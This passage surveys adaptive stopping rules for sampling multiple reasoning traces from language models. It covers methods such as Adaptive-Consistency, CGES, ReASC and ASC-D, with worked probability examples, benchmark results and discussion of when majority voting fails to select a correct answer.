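Aggarwal and colleagues tested the rule on three models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a limit of 40 traces. On mathematics problems, the rule used an average of 13.8 traces and achieved 73.1% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for the full 40.

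The 95% applies only on average over questions, and only if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The rule can do worse on a particular question. Suppose a model gives answer A in 60% of its traces and B in the rest. The first four traces all give A with probability 13% and all give B with probability 2.6%, so about one in six of the runs that stop after four traces returns B, the less common answer.

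*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds for every question, without assuming anything about how p is spread. Its test checks whether a chosen answer is the model's most common one. Sampling stops when that answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up and its probability is clearly higher than that of any answer that hasn't appeared yet. With a 5% limit on errors, these conditions require at least seven traces, even if all of them agree. The proof assumes that the traces are independent and that the user chose the answer before sampling, so a user who picks the leading answer from some traces has to test it on new ones.

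### Giving confident traces more weight

Adaptive-Consistency gives every trace equal weight, regardless of its confidence. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi et al., 2025) uses each trace's confidence both to choose the answer and to decide when to stop. For each candidate answer, it multiplies one factor per trace. The factor is the trace's confidence C if the trace gave that answer, and (1 − C)/(K − 1) if it gave another, where K is the number of candidates. CGES then normalizes the products across candidates so that they sum to 1, and stops sampling when the highest normalized score reaches a threshold.

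Suppose the first trace gives the answer 36 with confidence 0.9. The candidates are then 36, with a score of 0.9, and "any other answer". If a second trace also gives 36 with confidence 0.9, the score for 36 rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and sampling would stop after two traces under a threshold of 0.95. If the second trace instead gives 40 with confidence 0.6, the candidates become 36, 40 and "any other answer", the score for 36 falls to 0.82, and sampling continues.

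Unlike the purely count-based rules, CGES bounds the chance of returning a wrong answer after stopping, which is at most 1 − γ for a threshold of γ. The proof assumes that each trace's confidence equals the probability that the trace is right, that the wrong answers share the remaining probability evenly, and that the correct answer is among the candidates. Althoubi found that reasoning models' wrong answers often match, which violates the second assumption.

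A second proof does not assume that confidence is exact, but it shows only that the correct answer will eventually win. It requires the correct answer to gain more evidence per sampled trace, on average, than any wrong answer. With two candidates, a trace with confidence C adds log(C/(1 − C)) to its answer's score. If 40% of traces give the correct answer with confidence 0.9 and 60% give the wrong one with confidence 0.7, the average contributions are 0.88 and 0.51, so the correct answer wins although it would lose a majority vote. If both answers come with confidence 0.9, the wrong one wins, and sampling more traces does not correct the error.

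Aghazadeh and colleagues sampled at most 16 traces. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for AIME and GPQA Diamond, and Qwen2.5-7B for the other tests. The table gives accuracy and the average number of traces when confidence is measured by DeepConf's score for the least confident tenth of a trace.

| Test | Full vote, 16 traces | Adaptive-Consistency | CGES |
|---|---|---|---|
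| AIME 2024 | 77.3% | 77.3%, 9.8 traces | 77.7%, 5.6 traces |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.0% | 48.1%, 12.4 traces | 47.9%, 12.4 traces |
| MATH-500 | 81.2% | 81.2%, 7.4 traces | 81.0%, 4.9 traces |
| GSM8K | 94.2% | 94.2%, 5.0 traces | 94.1%, 2.4 traces |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.1% | 62.0%, 8.6 traces | 61.9%, 8.3 traces |
| Average | 73.0% | 72.6%, 8.6 traces | 72.5%, 6.7 traces |

Most of the saving comes from counting votes, which cuts the average number of traces from 16 to 8.6. Using confidence as well cuts it to 6.7. On GPQA Diamond, where confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, it saved no additional traces. Nearly all of the 0.4-point average loss in accuracy also comes from GPQA Diamond, but early stopping may not be the cause. A rule that stopped only when eight traces in a row agreed also lost 2 points there, even though the other eight traces could at most have tied the vote.

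The researchers chose each threshold using results on the test itself. They took the lowest one that came within 0.2 points of the full vote's accuracy, or the highest one they tried if none did. The close match in accuracy is therefore partly by design, and a threshold chosen in advance might save fewer traces. When confidence came from a process reward model, CGES used 1.25 traces on GSM8K and was slightly more accurate than the full vote, but its accuracy on AIME fell to 66.7%.

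Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, keep the Beta rule but change the counts. Their method, ReASC, first samples one trace and accepts its answer if the confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise it samples more, and each trace adds

max(1, exp(0.7z))

votes to its answer, where z is how many standard deviations its confidence lies above the average. A trace one standard deviation above average adds two votes. Two such traces with the same answer count as four, enough to stop.

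ReASC counts each trace as at least one vote, so its weights can only increase the apparent evidence. For two matching traces, the original rule gives a probability of 87.5%, but ReASC can give 97%, which is no longer the probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one. The first stage doesn't estimate this probability, since it accepts a single answer on confidence alone. Setting the confidence threshold requires either 128 labelled questions or a label-free method that assumes the confidence scores form two groups, with the higher group mostly correct.

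In January 2026, Kim and colleagues reported that, for Gemma-3-4B on GSM8K, ReASC used about 70% less computation than a 16-trace vote, and Adaptive-Consistency used 62.5% less. All three methods were about 92% accurate. With labelled questions, the first stage accepted 51% of the answers, and 98% of those were right. On the olympiad problems of Omni-Math, the savings fell to 31% for ReASC and 27% for Adaptive-Consistency. All five models tested were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and Kim and colleagues warn that systematic overconfidence could undermine the method.

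Sampling fewer traces doesn't always save time. A server can generate all 16 traces of a full vote at once, while these rules wait for each trace before deciding whether to sample another. CGES took about half as long as the full vote when the hardware ran one trace at a time, but with enough parallel capacity the full vote would probably finish first. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that sequential rules finish every trace they start. Cutting weak traces short, as DeepConf does, can therefore save more computation.

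### Observing a distribution from each trace

At the end of a trace on a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to every option, and sampling a single answer discards most of this information. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses all the probabilities. In one of its examples, Llama-3.2-3B assigned probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10 to options A to D at the end of a trace. Voting would keep only the sampled letter, which would be B less than half the time.

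Their method, ASC-D, tests whether one option is more common than another by keeping track of an imaginary gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets a fraction λ on B over A at every trace. If θᵢ(B) and θᵢ(A) are the two probabilities after trace i, then

wealth = Πᵢ (1 + λ(θᵢ(B) − θᵢ(A)))

With λ = 0.5, the example trace multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.17 = 1.085. ASC-D averages the wealth over several values of λ and stops when the leading option's wealth against every rival reaches a threshold, which is 60 for four options and a 5% limit on errors.

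If B were no more common than A, the bet would not be profitable on average, and the wealth would have at most a 1 in 60 chance of ever reaching 60. Three of the four options could wrongly appear to be the most common, so the total chance of error is at most 3/60, or 5%, whenever sampling stops. This guarantee requires independent traces but not a prior or calibrated confidence. ASC-D also requires a fixed list of possible answers and access to their probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

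In September 2026, Huang and colleagues reported that ASC-D used 46.4% to 95.6% fewer traces than an earlier rule that uses only the sampled answers. They tested it on 90 questions from MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, with the small model Qwen3-1.7B. But these savings depend on altered data, in which the researchers divided the scores behind the answer probabilities by 4, 8, 16 or 32 to make the options much more evenly matched. For example, dividing by 4 turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into about 0.76 and 0.24, and dividing by 32 turns them into about 0.54 and 0.46.

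With Qwen3-1.7B's original probabilities and a limit of 128 traces, ASC-D correctly identified the most common answer in 90.75% of runs, compared with 89.29% for a version of CITE. The advantage was larger for Llama-3.2-1B (56.6% against 37.5%). The Qwen result is probably the better guide for long-reasoning models, because reasoning models usually put nearly all the probability on one answer by the end of a trace, and the paper proves that the advantage disappears as the probabilities approach 0 and 1.

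### Agreement between a written solution and a program

Traces sampled from the same prompt often repeat the same approach, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) instead asked a model for one solution in words and one as a program, then ran the program to get its answer. The two formats tend to fail differently. For example, a written solution may contain an arithmetic error, while a program may use division where it needs a remainder.

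Their fastest method alternates between the two formats and stops as soon as any written answer matches any program's answer, or when one answer has a safe lead under the Beta rule. In April 2026, they tested it on five sets of mathematical, financial and table-based problems with five large models, including DeepSeek-R1. It stopped after two samples on 78.6% of problems and used 4.3 samples on average, compared with 7.2 for Adaptive-Consistency. Its accuracy was 85.4%, versus 84.6% for a vote over 40 written solutions.

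Saparkhan and colleagues call an answer safe if it is correct or if full sampling would also have given a wrong answer. For every model, at least 99% of the answers on which the formats agreed were safe. More sampling therefore rarely helps once the formats agree, but fewer than 99% of these answers may be correct. The formats can agree on a wrong answer when the model misreads the question in both. In one case, the model treated a business's break-even year as its first profitable year in both formats.

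The method also needs a model that writes good programs. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters solved only 19.2% of the MATH problems by writing programs. Fine-tuning raised this to 32.4%. Stopping at the first match then gave 49.8% accuracy, below the 51.4% of a full vote over written solutions.

### Spreading a fixed budget across questions

Stopping rules apply to each question separately, so the total number of traces depends on how many questions stop early. An operator with a fixed budget may prefer to move traces from easy questions to uncertain ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) samples two traces for every question, then divides the remaining budget among the questions on which the two disagree. With four questions and 16 traces, the first round uses eight. If the answers match on two questions, the other two get four more traces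 each, for a total of six per question.

The general version uses more than two initial traces to get a finer estimate of p, the chance that a trace is correct. It then gives the next trace to the question where it would most increase the chance of at least one correct answer. After m traces, that increase is p(1 − p)ᵐ. It is small for easy questions, which probably already have a correct answer, and for very hard ones, where another trace is unlikely to be correct.

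Nguyen tested the two-trace version in May 2026 on five models of 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and five benchmarks. With an average of four traces per question, accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than with exactly four traces for each question. The advantage shrank as the average number of traces increased and had mostly disappeared at 16. Adaptive-Consistency, with thresholds tuned to use the same average number of traces, did slightly better than the two-trace version on the two largest models and worse on the three smallest.

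These results may not carry over to long reasoning. With one trace, gpt-oss-20b solved only 57% of MATH-500, while in Del and colleagues' experiment it solved about 96% of the much harder AIME problems. It was therefore probably not reasoning at full length in this test. The method never returns to a question after two matching answers, even if both are wrong. It also gives the most traces to the hardest questions, where they may not help much. For Qwen2.5-7B, the hardest MATH-500 problems got an average of 5.6 traces and gained 1.3 points, while the next level got 4.2 and gained 2.4.

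### Finding a correct answer and selecting it

Apart from CGES, these statistical rules estimate whether the leading answer is the one the model gives most often. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes Adaptive-Consistency's probability this way. The most common answer can still be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' test, ASC-D met its 95% target for identifying the most common answer, but its answers were right only about 72% of the time.

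The rules may also stop soonest when a model is most consistently wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 90% of its traces, Adaptive-Consistency has a 66% chance of stopping on that answer after four traces. Sampling more traces wouldn't help, because the full vote would almost always produce the same answer.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, argued that extra samples can strengthen a confident mistake. In the earlier example, where a model answers 40 in 60% of its traces and the correct 36 in the rest, more traces make a majority vote less accurate, even though five traces have about a 92% chance of including at least one 36. After 100 traces split 60 to 40, the Beta rule would give a probability of about 98% that 40 is the more common answer, which is true even though 40 is wrong.

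Bay and Yearick used samples released by other researchers to measure how often a model generates a correct answer that voting fails to select. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated at least one correct answer to every GSM8K problem in the set, but voting selected the correct answer for 87%. With 256 samples per problem, Llama-3.2-1B generated a correct answer for 88% of MATH-500 problems, and voting selected it for 45%.

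The title is stronger than the average results support. Voting raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from about 27% for a single answer to 45%, and accuracy then levelled off at around 64 samples without falling much. As in Bahuguna's test, gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Both Llama models are small and not trained for long reasoning, so the size of the gap may be very different for current reasoning models.

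A correct answer can win the vote without a majority. Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct answer in over half of its samples on only 20% of the problems, but the correct answer was the most common one on 45%, because the wrong answers were scattered. This supports comparing the most common answer with the runner-up, as Adaptive-Consistency does, instead of waiting for a majority.

A system needs information beyond the vote to select a correct answer that isn't the most common one. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that more samples can make a correct answer more likely to appear without making it easier to recognize, and lists program tests and proof checking among the signals that could help. With a perfect checker, a system can stop at the first trace that passes. In the example where 40% of traces give 36, this takes 2.5 traces on average.

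Stopping at the first answer that an imperfect checker accepts is riskier on hard questions. Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If 40% of a model's traces are correct, the first accepted answer is wrong 7% of the time. If only 2% are correct, that answer is wrong 71% of the time.
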